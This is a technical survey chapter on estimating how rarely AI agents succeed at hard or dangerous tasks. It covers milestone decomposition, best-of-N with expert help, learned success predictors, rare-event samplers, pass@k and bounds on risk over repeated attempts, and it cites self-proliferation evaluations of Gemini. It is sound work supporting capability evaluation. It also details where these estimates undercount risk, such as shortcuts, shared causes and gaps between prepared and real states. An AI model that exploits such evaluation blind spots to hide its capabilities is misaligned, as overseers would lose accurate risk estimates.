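The milestone method divides a task into intermediate results, *M*<sub>1</sub> to *M*<sub>*n*</sub>, that the agent must reach in a fixed order. For each milestone, the evaluators start the agent from a prepared state in which a person has already completed the earlier ones. They run it several times from there and record how often it reaches the next milestone. They then multiply the rates, because

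Pr(success) = Pr(*M*<sub>1</sub>) × Pr(*M*<sub>2</sub> | *M*<sub>1</sub>) × … × Pr(*M*<sub>*n*</sub> | *M*<sub>*n*−1</sub>).

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each with probability 1/20, so that it completes the task with probability 1/400. In 100 complete runs, it has a 78% chance of never succeeding, and only about five runs will reach the first milestone. If the evaluators instead start 100 runs at the beginning and 100 at the first milestone, they can expect about five successes from each set, and multiplying the two success rates gives a usable estimate.

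With *N* independent runs per milestone, the variance of the product is lower than that of *N* complete runs by exactly

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(*N* − 1)/*N*².

In the example, this cuts the variance to about a tenth. Højmark and colleagues show that splitting a task into more than two milestones never raises the variance either.

Phuong and colleagues used the method to test whether models could spread and sustain themselves without human help. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for "Implement paper", a task with four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all 40 of their unguided runs, ten per milestone. From these failures, Phuong and colleagues derived an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete attempt succeeds. Their Bayesian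 calculation starts by treating every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely at each milestone, then updates on the failures. The true probability has only a 2.5% posterior chance of exceeding the bound.

Forty complete runs that all failed would have given an upper bound of 8.8%, more than 200 times the milestone-based figure. The difference comes from the assumptions about how the milestones combine.

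### What the prepared states leave out

Let *g*(*h*) be the probability that the tested agent completes the task from history *h* with its remaining budget. It satisfies the Bellman recursion without the maximum, because the agent's own policy chooses the actions:

*g*(*h*) = Σ<sub>*h*′</sub> Pr(*h*′ | *h*) *g*(*h*′).

The success probability of a complete run is the value of *g* at the start. The last factor in the milestone product should be the average of *g* over all the situations in which the agent itself reaches the second-to-last milestone. A single prepared state may not be typical of those situations.

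Suppose an agent finishes the first half of a program in 10% of runs. In half of those runs its code is tidy, and it completes the task with probability 0.4. In the other half the code is messy, and the probability is 0.02. The average is 0.21, so the agent completes the whole task with probability 0.021. An evaluator who starts the agent from tidy, prepared code will measure 0.4 and multiply by 0.1 to get 0.04, nearly twice the true value. Prepared code that the agent finds hard to work with would cause the opposite error. The number of steps left also matters, since an agent that reaches the halfway point on its own has already used some of them.

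The error can be much larger if something early in a run determines the rest of it. Suppose an agent picks a good plan in 5% of runs and then passes all four milestones, but in the other 95% picks a plan that fails at every stage. Its success probability is then 5%. If it picks a new plan whenever it starts from a prepared state, it passes each milestone in 5% of those runs, and multiplying the four rates gives about 6 in a million. With ten runs per milestone, there is a 13% chance that all 40 runs fail. The evaluator would then report a success probability below 1 in 2,700, when the true value is 1 in 20.

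In their reanalysis of the Gemini record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a similar example about the risk over many attempts. Any such calculation must assume that an agent succeeds at least as often from prepared states as from the states it would reach on its own, and runs from prepared states cannot test this assumption.

Engineers use a related method called subset simulation, which *SCARCE* (2026) describes as long established for estimating how rarely structures fail. It sets a series of thresholds leading up to failure, usually spaced so that a fixed share of simulations passes each one (*Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, 2025). If that share is 1 in 10, six thresholds reach an event with a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 independent simulations per threshold, or 6,000 in all, the standard error is about 23% of the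 true value. Without thresholds, the same precision would take about 18.5 million complete simulations.

Subset simulation draws its starting points from the states that passed the previous threshold, using a random walk that stays within that set. This avoids the bias of starting from a single prepared state. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to continue from its own earlier successes, as Højmark and colleagues did in their test. But if only a few runs pass an early milestone, every later result depends on those few.

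### Expert best-of-*N*

When an agent made no progress even from a milestone, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help it needed. At each step, the model wrote *N* possible completions, and the scaffold ranked them by the probability the model assigned to each. A human expert read down the list and picked the first one that would make progress. Choosing the completion at rank *i* counted as log<sub>2</sub>(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help.

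A choice that carries *b* bits of information has probability 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, so choosing the completion ranked *i* has weight 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). The weights are 1/2 for the top completion, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third, and they sum to 1 over all ranks. The estimated success probability is the product of the weights over all steps.

Højmark and colleagues compare best-of-*N* to importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. Importance sampling draws samples from a distribution *q* in which the event is common, then corrects for the difference from the real distribution *p* by weighting each sample *x* by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). In best-of-*N*, the expert's choices serve as *q*, but the weights depend only on rank.

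The problem is clearest for easy steps. If every completion makes progress, the expert changes nothing and the weight should be 1, but the method assigns 1/2. An agent that needs 20 such steps would always succeed, but its estimated success probability would be about one in a million. Adding trivial steps to an easy task can therefore give it the same score as a hard task, so no formula can convert the scores into success probabilities.

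The size of the error at one step is easy to calculate if rank says nothing about quality. Let *c* be the fraction of completions that make progress, which is also the agent's chance of making progress without help. With enough completions to choose from, the average weight is

*c* × Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (1 − *c*)<sup>*i*−1</sup>/(*i*(*i* + 1)).

| Chance of progress without help (*c*) | Average weight |
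|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

The weight is too low in every row, especially for easy steps. It can also be too high if good completions are rare but tend to rank near the top. But most long tasks contain many easy steps, so underestimates are more likely.

### How the two methods performed

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten short tasks with two to eight milestones each. They say the tasks come mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, but their task list labels only four as GAIA tasks. One of the ten tasks is to work out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run the distance to the Moon. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks and GPT-3.5 the other four. For each task, the researchers collected 100 complete runs of at most 30 messages and 100 samples per milestone. Samples for later milestones continued from the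 agent's own successes on earlier ones.

The researchers graded the complete runs in two ways. Strict grading required the right answer at every milestone, in order, and the right final answer. The other method required only the right final answer, which is what usually matters in practice. The table shows five of the ten tasks.

| Task | Complete runs, strict grading | Complete runs, final answer only | Milestone estimate (upper 97.5% limit) | Expert best-of-*N* |
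|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and run a program twice | 1% | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
| Calculate with a Fibonacci number | 27% | 29% | 25% (33%) | 1.7% |
| Solve puzzles hidden in folders | 46% | 79% | 39% (48%) | 0.4% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 58% | 91% | 56% (65%) | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95% (97%) | 0.4% |

The milestone method did well under strict grading. The success rate from complete runs fell outside the method's 97.5% interval only on the program-editing task, where that rate was based on a single success.

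When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten measured rates were above the intervals. Two of the seven were above by less than 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 runs. But the milestone estimate was below the measured rate on all ten tasks, and on the puzzles it was about half the measured rate.

This happened because agents reached the right answer by other routes. In the puzzle task, 79 runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 of them had submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The milestone product leaves out the other 33. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose steps depend on each other, which should favour the method, and they expect larger errors on tasks such as debugging a big program, where an agent can fix the faults in many orders.

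Expert best-of-*N* greatly underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates showed little relation to the measured rates. It estimated a 0.4% success rate on the doubling task, which the agent almost always completed. The test used only three expert-guided runs per task, with 16 completions per step. The researchers also left failed runs out of the average, which can only have raised the estimates.

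Nearly all of these tasks had success probabilities of at least 20%, because measuring much lower probabilities directly takes too many complete runs. The test therefore shows the direction of the errors better than their size on tasks that agents almost never complete. Both methods were early attempts at the problem, and Højmark and colleagues recommended that evaluators instead use methods from the older literature on rare events.

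### Learned predictors of success

If an evaluator knew *g*(*h*), the probability of success from each history, they could estimate an agent's success probability without observing any successes, because the average of *g* over all runs at any fixed step equals the success probability of a complete run. Suppose that after 20 steps, 10% of an agent's runs have a 1% chance of success and the rest have none. The agent's overall success probability is then 0.1%. An evaluator who knew these values could stop every run at step 20, multiply the fraction that still have a chance by 1%, and get the same precision as from complete runs with about 1/110 as many runs.

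Several groups have trained models to predict *g* from partial runs. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), a paper on robots, points out that the prediction with the lowest expected Brier score is *g*(*h*).

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent in ALFWorld to state, at every step, its chance of eventual success. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In a related experiment on recorded runs, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted success about as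 well as the trained confidence did in two of three environments.

Other predictors monitor an agent from outside. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, trained theirs on more than 21,000 runs from three benchmarks and tested them on agents that were not in the training data. They saved 13–26% of all steps by stopping runs whose outcome looked clear. The predictions were right in 89–97% of the stopped runs, and each agent's overall score changed by one or two percentage points on average. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports a similar result, with 45% of runs stopped early at 84% accuracy on one benchmark and 37% at 90% accuracy on another.

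These results are useful for ordinary benchmarks but provide little evidence about rare successes. If an agent succeeds in 1 run out of 1,000, a program that always predicts failure is right 99.9% of the time but never identifies a success. An error of one percentage point in the score would be ten times the agent's actual success rate. Shi and colleagues also found that failure was easier to predict than success. On Toolathlon, a set of difficult tool-use tasks, their success predictor almost never reached the confidence needed to stop a run.

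A predictor can also be wrong about a particular agent. In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) audited a predictor of the same design on agents it had not seen. Cao found no general miscalibration, but the predictor's confidence in success was about 0.14 too high for GPT-5 mini, and its confidence in failure about 0.11 too high for Claude Opus 4.6.

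Early predictions, which would save the most computation, may be the least reliable. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu and colleagues tested predictors of future reward that a standard training method produces. The predictors ranked alternative actions hardly better than chance when the end of the task was far away.

The basic difficulty is a shortage of successful examples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that ordinary runs contain only one success per 1/*p* attempts, so learning *g* is itself a rare-event problem. At the first step, *g* is the number the evaluator wants to know.

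### Newer rare-event estimators

Højmark and colleagues recommended weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since adapted it to text generation in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The method spends more computation on partial outputs that look promising and uses weights to correct for this.

Suppose an evaluator starts 100 runs, each with weight 0.01, and after a while 5 look promising and 95 do not. The evaluator replaces the 100 runs with 50 copies drawn from the promising runs and 50 drawn from the rest. Each promising copy gets weight 0.05/50 = 0.001, and each of the others gets 0.95/50 = 0.019. All copies then continue at random, and the evaluator may repeat the procedure. The estimated success probability is the total weight of the runs that succeed.

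This estimate is unbiased no matter how the evaluator groups the runs, even if the "promising" ones are no better than the rest. Unlike the milestone method, it counts every route to success. But its precision depends heavily on the grouping. In one experiment, a small model wrote a toxic story about 12 times in a million. Grouping first by the model's internal activations and later by a toxicity score was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient. Random grouping was even worse and gave an estimate of exactly zero about nine times out of ten.

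To use the method on an agent, an evaluator would have to copy the agent's whole environment in the middle of a run. This is easy for a container with files, but not for a live website or a conversation with a person.

Yang and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of rare events. They change the model's weights until the rare event becomes common, then multiply each result by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the changed one. They tested the method on events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about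 16 of the true probability, which is imprecise but can distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million.

For an agent, the environment's probabilities cancel out of the ratio, because the environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever model chose it. The ratio is therefore a product over the tokens the model wrote. If the two models' probabilities differ by an average factor of only 1.001 per token, this product reaches about 22,000 after 10,000 tokens, and a few runs with very large ratios could dominate the estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related method that steers a model's activations instead of changing its weights.

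Yang et al. and the weighted-ensemble researchers both tested their methods on text a model writes in reply to a fixed prompt. It is still unclear how well such estimators work for agents that use tools over thousands of steps. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as in its infancy.

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on how small a success probability evaluators can ignore. If they can ignore anything under 10%, 29 straight failures in complete runs are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is below that threshold, and no other method is worth its extra assumptions. At a threshold of 1%, doing enough complete runs is often still feasible. For much smaller probabilities, evaluators have to use one of the other methods, each of which has its own warning signs.

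| Method | Best use | Signs that it is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs | Probabilities above about 3/*N* | All runs fail for the same trivial reason, such as a broken tool |
| Milestones | Tasks with only one possible order of steps | A complete run succeeds without passing every milestone, or results change with the prepared state |
| Expert best-of-*N* | Finding the steps at which an agent needs help | Anyone reads the score as a probability |
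| Learned predictor | Saving computation when successes are fairly common | Its training data contain few successes, or step number and output length predict just as well |
| Weighted ensemble | Environments that the evaluator can copy, with a good measure of progress | Most repetitions give zero and a few give large values |
| Importance sampling | Models whose weights or activations the evaluator can change | A few runs carry most of the total weight |

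Evaluators can check any of these methods by first applying it to an easier version of the task, on which the same agent succeeds in perhaps 5% of complete runs. If the method gives a rate far from 5%, evaluators have no reason to trust its estimate for the harder version. A rate close to 5% is encouraging, but the method could still be wrong on the harder version, which may have shortcuts that the easier one lacks. Complete runs of the real task are also worth part of the budget, because a single genuine success in 100 runs would refute an estimated probability of one in a million.

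## From one attempt to many: success over repeated tries

An agent that completes a task in 1 run out of 100 will fail most tests, but someone who runs it 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Few real tasks allow only one try. To judge what an agent can do over many tries, evaluators need to know how often a single try succeeds and what carries over from one try to the next.

### At least one success, or success every time

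For *k* tries at the same task, pass@*k* is the probability that at least one succeeds, and pass^*k* (read "pass hat *k*") is the probability that all of them do. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> and pass^*k* = *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

With *p* = 0.75 and three tries, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. With ten tries, pass@10 is almost 100% and pass^10 is 6%.

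Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@*k* for tools where one success is enough, and pass^*k* for agents that users expect to work every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents deal with customers of shops and airlines, proposed pass^*k* to measure this reliability. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a set of 25 banking tasks, the models listed as Grok and Sol each completed 20 tasks at least once in eight attempts, so both had a pass@8 of 80%. But Sol completed eight tasks every time and Grok only one, so pass^8 was 32% for Sol and 4% for Grok.

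For a dangerous task, an attacker may need only one success, so pass@*k* is usually the relevant measure. It assumes that the attacker can tell which try worked. If a reliable test exists, a simple program can rerun the agent up to *k* times until the test passes, and the program and agent together succeed with probability pass@*k*. Retries can then make up for a weaker model. On the yes-or-no tasks of *CausalDS* (2026), a data-science benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's pass@*k* hardly rose with more tries. GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B were much less consistent, but their pass@5 approached Astra's.

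pass@*k* is not a substitute for elicitation, however. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that it describes repeated sampling from the current policy, and neither predicts nor bounds what the model could achieve after training.

### Estimating both from a limited number of runs

If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* independent runs, the standard unbiased estimates are

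pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*) and pass^*k* ≈ C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The first formula gives the share of all such choices that include at least one success. With two successes in ten runs, it estimates pass@5 as 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup> gives only 67%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut is consistently too low on average. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimate of pass@*k* exists with fewer than *k* runs.

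If all *n* runs fail, the estimate of pass@*k* and its estimated standard error are both zero, but success may still be possible. After ten straight failures, the 95% upper bound from the previous section is 26% per run, and an agent with that success probability has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten more runs. In general, an evaluator who sees *n* failures in a row cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a 95% chance of at least one success in the next *n* runs. To show at the same confidence that the risk of at least one success in 100 independent runs is at most 1%, an evaluator would need about 29,800 failures in a row.

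### When the tries are not independent

The formulas also apply only when *p* is the success probability on one particular task. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) used records of a coding agent, OpenHands, on 500 tasks from SWE-bench. The agent completed 59.7% of them with one attempt and an estimated 70.0% with up to four. If every task had a success probability of 0.597, four independent attempts would complete 97%. The estimated gain was much smaller because the tasks that remained after a failure were mostly hard. Retrying also raised the average cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32, and the completions added by the fourth attempt cost about $10 each.

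Even on a single task, a common cause can make tries succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent needs a website that is online on half of all days, and it always succeeds when the site is up. If an evaluator makes five runs on the same day, pass@5 and pass^5 are both 50%. With independent runs, they would be 97% and 3%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows more generally that if the success probability depends on a hidden state that all the tries share, pass^*k* is at least as high as the independence formula predicts, and pass@*k* is at most as high. The hidden state can change between tries for an attacker who tries on five different days, so a test on one day would underestimate that attacker's chances.

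The common cause may lie in the test setup. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found dependent errors in runs that shared a random seed or a prompt, and no sign of dependence when the answers were drawn separately. The cause may also lie in the model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents built on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. Both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the roughly 15% expected if their failures were independent. Some of this overlap may arise because some missions were harder for any agent, or because one agent handed its work to the other. The association was weaker but still strong between agents from different vendors that worked in parallel.

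### What a failure erases

So far, each try has started from the beginning. In many real tasks, though, some progress survives a failure. A hacker whose exploit crashes may still have the password they found an hour earlier. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study how much keeping such progress affects risk over many tries.

In their model, a task consists of *k* milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order, and the agent has a budget of *B* attempts. An attempt here is one try at the next milestone, so even a flawless run through the task uses *k* of them. A reset rule determines what a failure erases:

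- Under full reset, the agent returns to the start of the task.
- Under full retention, it keeps every milestone it has passed and loses only the attempt.
- With checkpoints, it returns to the last one. The milestones between two checkpoints form a segment.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. Under full reset, the agent completes the task only if it has *k* successes in a row. Such a run can end at any attempt from *k* to *B*, so it has *B* − *k* + 1 possible positions. It occurs at each position with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>, so the probability of completing the task is at most (*B* − *k* + 1)*p*<sup>*k*</sup>. If *B* is much larger than *k*, this bound is roughly *Bp*<sup>*k*</sup>.

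Under full retention, the agent needs *k* successes anywhere among its *B* attempts. There are C(*B*, *k*) ways to place them, which is close to *B*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*! for large *B*. Multiplying by *p*<sup>*k*</sup> gives a success probability of approximately (*Bp*)<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*!.

Both approximations hold for large budgets and small values of *p*. The first also requires *Bp*<sup>*k*</sup> to be small, and the second requires *Bp* to be small. Otherwise, the agent has a good chance of succeeding in several positions, and adding their probabilities counts the same outcome more than once.

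With four milestones, *p* = 0.001 and 100 attempts, the probability of completing the task is about 1 in 10 billion under full reset and 1 in 240,000 under full retention. Doubling the budget roughly doubles the probability under full reset and multiplies it by about 16 under full retention. With a checkpoint halfway through the task, the probability is about *B*²*p*<sup>4</sup>/2, or 1 in 200 million.

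The reset rule also determines how much testing a safety claim requires. Suppose evaluators want to show, with 97.5% confidence, that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task within a million attempts. If every test run fails, they need about 1,200 runs under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

With checkpoints, evaluators learn more about the risk from testing some segments than others. If *p* = 0.01, a segment with one milestone takes about 100 attempts on average, so an agent with 10,000 attempts will almost certainly complete it. A segment with three milestones takes about a million, so the agent will rarely complete it. Testing the short segment therefore does little to bound the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that when the overall risk is small, the most efficient test plans divide nearly all runs equally among the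 milestones of the segments that the agent would rarely complete.

### A bound that covers agents that adapt

Real agents do not repeat the same independent gamble. They change their approach after a failure, remember what happened and sometimes get help from people. The domination lemma of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues shows that the simple chain can still give an upper bound on their success. It has three conditions:

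- The agent can move only as the chain does. It cannot skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route, and a failure erases everything that the reset rule says it erases.
- Every attempt uses one unit of the budget.
- After every possible history, the probability that the next attempt at milestone *i* succeeds is at most *p*<sub>*i*</sub>.

Under these conditions, the agent's probability of completing the task within *B* attempts is at most that of an independent chain whose attempts succeed with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*k*</sub>.

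The proof uses backward induction. Let *W*<sub>*R*</sub>(*i*) be the probability that the chain completes the task when it has passed *i* milestones and has *R* attempts left, and let *r*(*i*) be the number of milestones it keeps after a failure. Then

*W*<sub>*R*</sub>(*i*) = *p*<sub>*i*+1</sub> *W*<sub>*R*−1</sub>(*i* + 1) + (1 − *p*<sub>*i*+1</sub>) *W*<sub>*R*−1</sub>(*r*(*i*)).

With no attempts left, the agent and the chain are in the same position. Now assume that the bound holds with *R* − 1 attempts left. Take an agent that has passed *i* milestones, and let *a* be the probability that its next attempt succeeds, given its whole history. Its chance of completing the task is at most

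*a* *W*<sub>*R*−1</sub>(*i* + 1) + (1 − *a*) *W*<sub>*R*−1</sub>(*r*(*i*)).

Being further along never lowers the chance of success, because a chain that starts further back has to pass the milestones in between first. So *W*<sub>*R*−1</sub>(*i* + 1) is at least *W*<sub>*R*−1</sub>(*r*(*i*)), and replacing *a* with its upper limit *p*<sub>*i*+1</sub> cannot decrease the expression. The result is exactly *W*<sub>*R*</sub>(*i*), so the bound also holds with *R* attempts left.

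The cap must hold after every history, not just on average. In a counterexample from the same paper, an agent has two attempts to pass two milestones and keeps its progress between attempts. A hidden coin flip at the start makes all attempts succeed with probability *r* and all fail otherwise. An evaluator who tests each milestone in fresh runs measures a success probability of *r* for each. The chain then predicts a completion probability of *r*², but the true value is *r*. If *r* = 0.1, the risk is 10% instead of 1%. The third condition fails because an agent that has passed the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

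A shared cause can also make the chain too pessimistic. With the same hidden coin and *r* = 0.1, an agent with six attempts still succeeds with probability 10%, because more attempts cannot change the coin. The chain gives 11% for six attempts and approaches 100% as the budget grows.

### Ten failures at each of four milestones

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to the Gemini record from the previous section, in which each model failed ten runs at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts an agent could make with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1%.

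The analytic bound covers every combination of the four milestone probabilities that gives 40 failures at least a 2.5% chance of occurring. If all four probabilities are equal, the largest qualifying value is 8.8%. Then *p*<sup>4</sup> is about 0.00006, and (*B* − 3)*p*<sup>4</sup> stays below 1% up to *B* = 169. No other qualifying combination has a larger product, so the bound for full reset is 169 attempts.

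A computer-assisted proof raises this to 185. The analytic bound counts nearly every attempt as a possible start of a successful run, but some attempts go to later milestones in runs that then fail. The method cannot certify 186 because the risk with equal probabilities is above 1% at 186 attempts.

If the agent keeps its progress, the same 40 failures cover only 10 attempts. Suppose evaluators allow 185 attempts because they wrongly expect failures to restart the task. If the agent has an 8.8% chance of success at each milestone, which the record does not rule out, its chance of completing the task would be above 99.9%.

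The paper also varies the number of milestones and test runs:

| Milestones | Failed runs at each | Attempts covered if failures restart the task (analytic bound) | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Doubling the number of test runs multiplies the attempts covered by more than ten under full reset and roughly doubles them under full retention. The last row should make readers cautious, because going from four milestones to six adds only 20 failed runs but increases the full-reset figure more than a thousandfold. Most of that increase comes from the assumption that the agent really must pass two more milestones, each with its own cap.

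The number of runs covered also depends on the statistical method. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' calculation covers 166 complete runs under full reset. Phuong and colleagues' bound of 1 in 2,700 per complete run, based on the same record, would cover only about 27 independent runs at a risk of 1%. Their bound is Bayesian, so its 97.5% refers to belief about this agent, while the 97.5% in the newer calculation refers to how often the procedure avoids a false guarantee. For this reason, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues do not compare the two bounds.

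### Whether prepared states can stand in for real ones

All these guarantees rest on the untested assumption described in the previous section, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. The assumption is that success probabilities measured from prepared states are upper limits for the states an agent reaches in real use, whatever its history. A small violation can remove most of the guarantee. If the agent is twice as likely to pass each milestone in real use as the tests allow, the risk under full reset rises 16-fold and the analytic bound falls from 169 attempts to 13.

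An agent might do better from its own states because it understands code it wrote, or because its record contains details that a person left out of the prepared version. Højmark and colleagues continued from the agent's own successes, which evaluators cannot do when every run fails. In that case, evaluators can still prepare several states for each milestone, including some from a stronger model's runs, and check whether the results vary. That would reveal some problems but could not prove that the assumption holds.

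A shortcut past the milestones, like those in Højmark and colleagues' puzzle task, breaks the first condition of the lemma. If a shortcut to a dangerous goal works in 1 of 1,000 complete runs, it alone creates a risk of almost 10% over 100 independent runs, whatever the results of the milestone tests. Runs that start halfway through the task will probably miss a shortcut that begins at the start, and ten runs from the start are too few to find it.

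Under the lemma's third condition, an agent may learn between attempts, but its success probability must never rise above the cap. Feedback can raise that probability a lot. On one benchmark in *Seq@K* (2026), independent sampling solved at most about 14% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% within five attempts when given feedback after each failure.

Memory without useful feedback may help much less. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) reset failed puzzles to the same starting position and let agents retry with no memory, with their earlier history, or with a structured account of what had gone wrong. Memory had no clear effect on how often they solved the puzzle. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) could not determine whether memory raised the success rate of retries on real software bugs, although agents with memory less often gave up without changing any code.

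Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, tested whether agents that program robots learn from experience or merely benefit from more tries. They compared one long session with the best of three short ones that used the same total time, and agents with a library of code and notes from earlier tasks with agents without one. The library raised success by an average of 12 percentage points where a model's success rate without it was 30–80%, but by only 3 points where that rate was below 30%. The weakest models rarely reused what they had saved.

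This is mildly reassuring for tasks that an agent almost always fails, but an agent can also use a library from another source. On the hardest group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 46.9% of the time without a library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one from another model. A person could therefore help an agent exceed a cap it would never have exceeded alone by giving it notes from a better model or a successful attacker.

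Learning can also make a full reset nearly equivalent to full retention. If an agent loses access to a system but remembers the exploit that got it in, it can probably pass the first milestones again immediately. Erasing the agent's files but not its notes would make the task appear to start over, even though its success probabilities at those milestones would be near 1.

*Shared causes.* Like the hidden coin, an unpatched server or a newly published exploit can help at several milestones in the same campaign. Complete runs can reveal this effect, but if the cause is present in only 1 run in 1,000, evaluators would need thousands of complete runs to see it.

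### What to record about resets and retries

Evaluators should first list which of these a failure erases: files, running programs, accounts, access to other systems, discovered passwords, the model's own notes and the record it can read. They should do the same for the real setting that the test represents. For example, a company may block an intruder's account but leave the stolen password valid. If evaluators don't know what a real failure would erase, the calculation that assumes nothing is erased gives the more cautious result.

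Evaluators should also state the unit they are counting, since 166 complete runs and 166 attempts at single milestones are very different amounts of effort. For each milestone, they should record how they made the prepared state, how much budget and memory the agent had there, and how many runs they started from it. To use the bounds above, they have to choose the milestones and the number of runs before they see any results. They should report any run that skipped a milestone, and withdraw the all-failures guarantee if any test run succeeds.

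A good record of retries lists every attempt in order, with its outcome, its cost, the feedback that followed it and anything the agent carried over. Huang notes that we cannot tell from independent retries how an agent would do with feedback, and that resetting the prompt and files does not guarantee independence. So the record should also give the date, random seed and any outside services that several runs shared. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that published results often omit even the number of runs.

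Evaluators should keep a reference solution that passes the grader. Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails a task 100 times out of 100, the task is usually broken. A long record of failures on a broken task is no evidence that the agent is safe.

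## Averaging success over a set of tasks

Evaluators usually publish one average for a whole set of tasks. A leaderboard score of 60% could come from an agent that passes every task six times in ten, or from one that always passes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and never passes the others.

Let *p*<sub>*i*</sub>(π) be the success probability of policy π on task *i*, and let *w*<sub>*i*</sub> be the weight of that task, with all the weights adding up to 1. The average is

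*A*(π) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub>(π) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>(π) + … + *w*<sub>*m*</sub>*p*<sub>*m*</sub>(π).

Most leaderboards give all *m* tasks the same weight, 1/*m*. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* gives an example with unequal weights. An agent succeeds with probability 0.2 on a task that makes up three quarters of the work and 0.8 on the other task. Its weighted average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, while equal weights would give 0.5.

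### The average as one decision process

The average is itself a success probability. If we pick a task at random, choosing task *i* with probability *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the agent attempts it, the agent succeeds with probability *A*(π). The value of a policy in Mifrani and Noll (2025) has the same form. It is the sum of the expected rewards from each starting state, weighted by the probability of starting there.

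Choosing the task by lottery adds one chance move at the start, so the existence theorem still applies. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) models each of its 507 office tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, as a partially observable decision process with a step limit and a final reward of 1 or 0. A lottery over these tasks gives a process of the same kind that is one step longer. If the number of actions is finite, some deterministic policy attains the highest possible average success.

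How high that average is depends on whether the agent finds out which task it has drawn. Suppose a prize is behind the left door in one task and behind the right door in another, the two tasks are equally likely, and the agent may open one door. An agent that is told which door is right can always succeed, so its best average is 1. An agent that is not told, and opens the left door with probability *q*, has an average of

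0.5 × *q* + 0.5 × (1 − *q*) = 0.5,

whatever *q* is.

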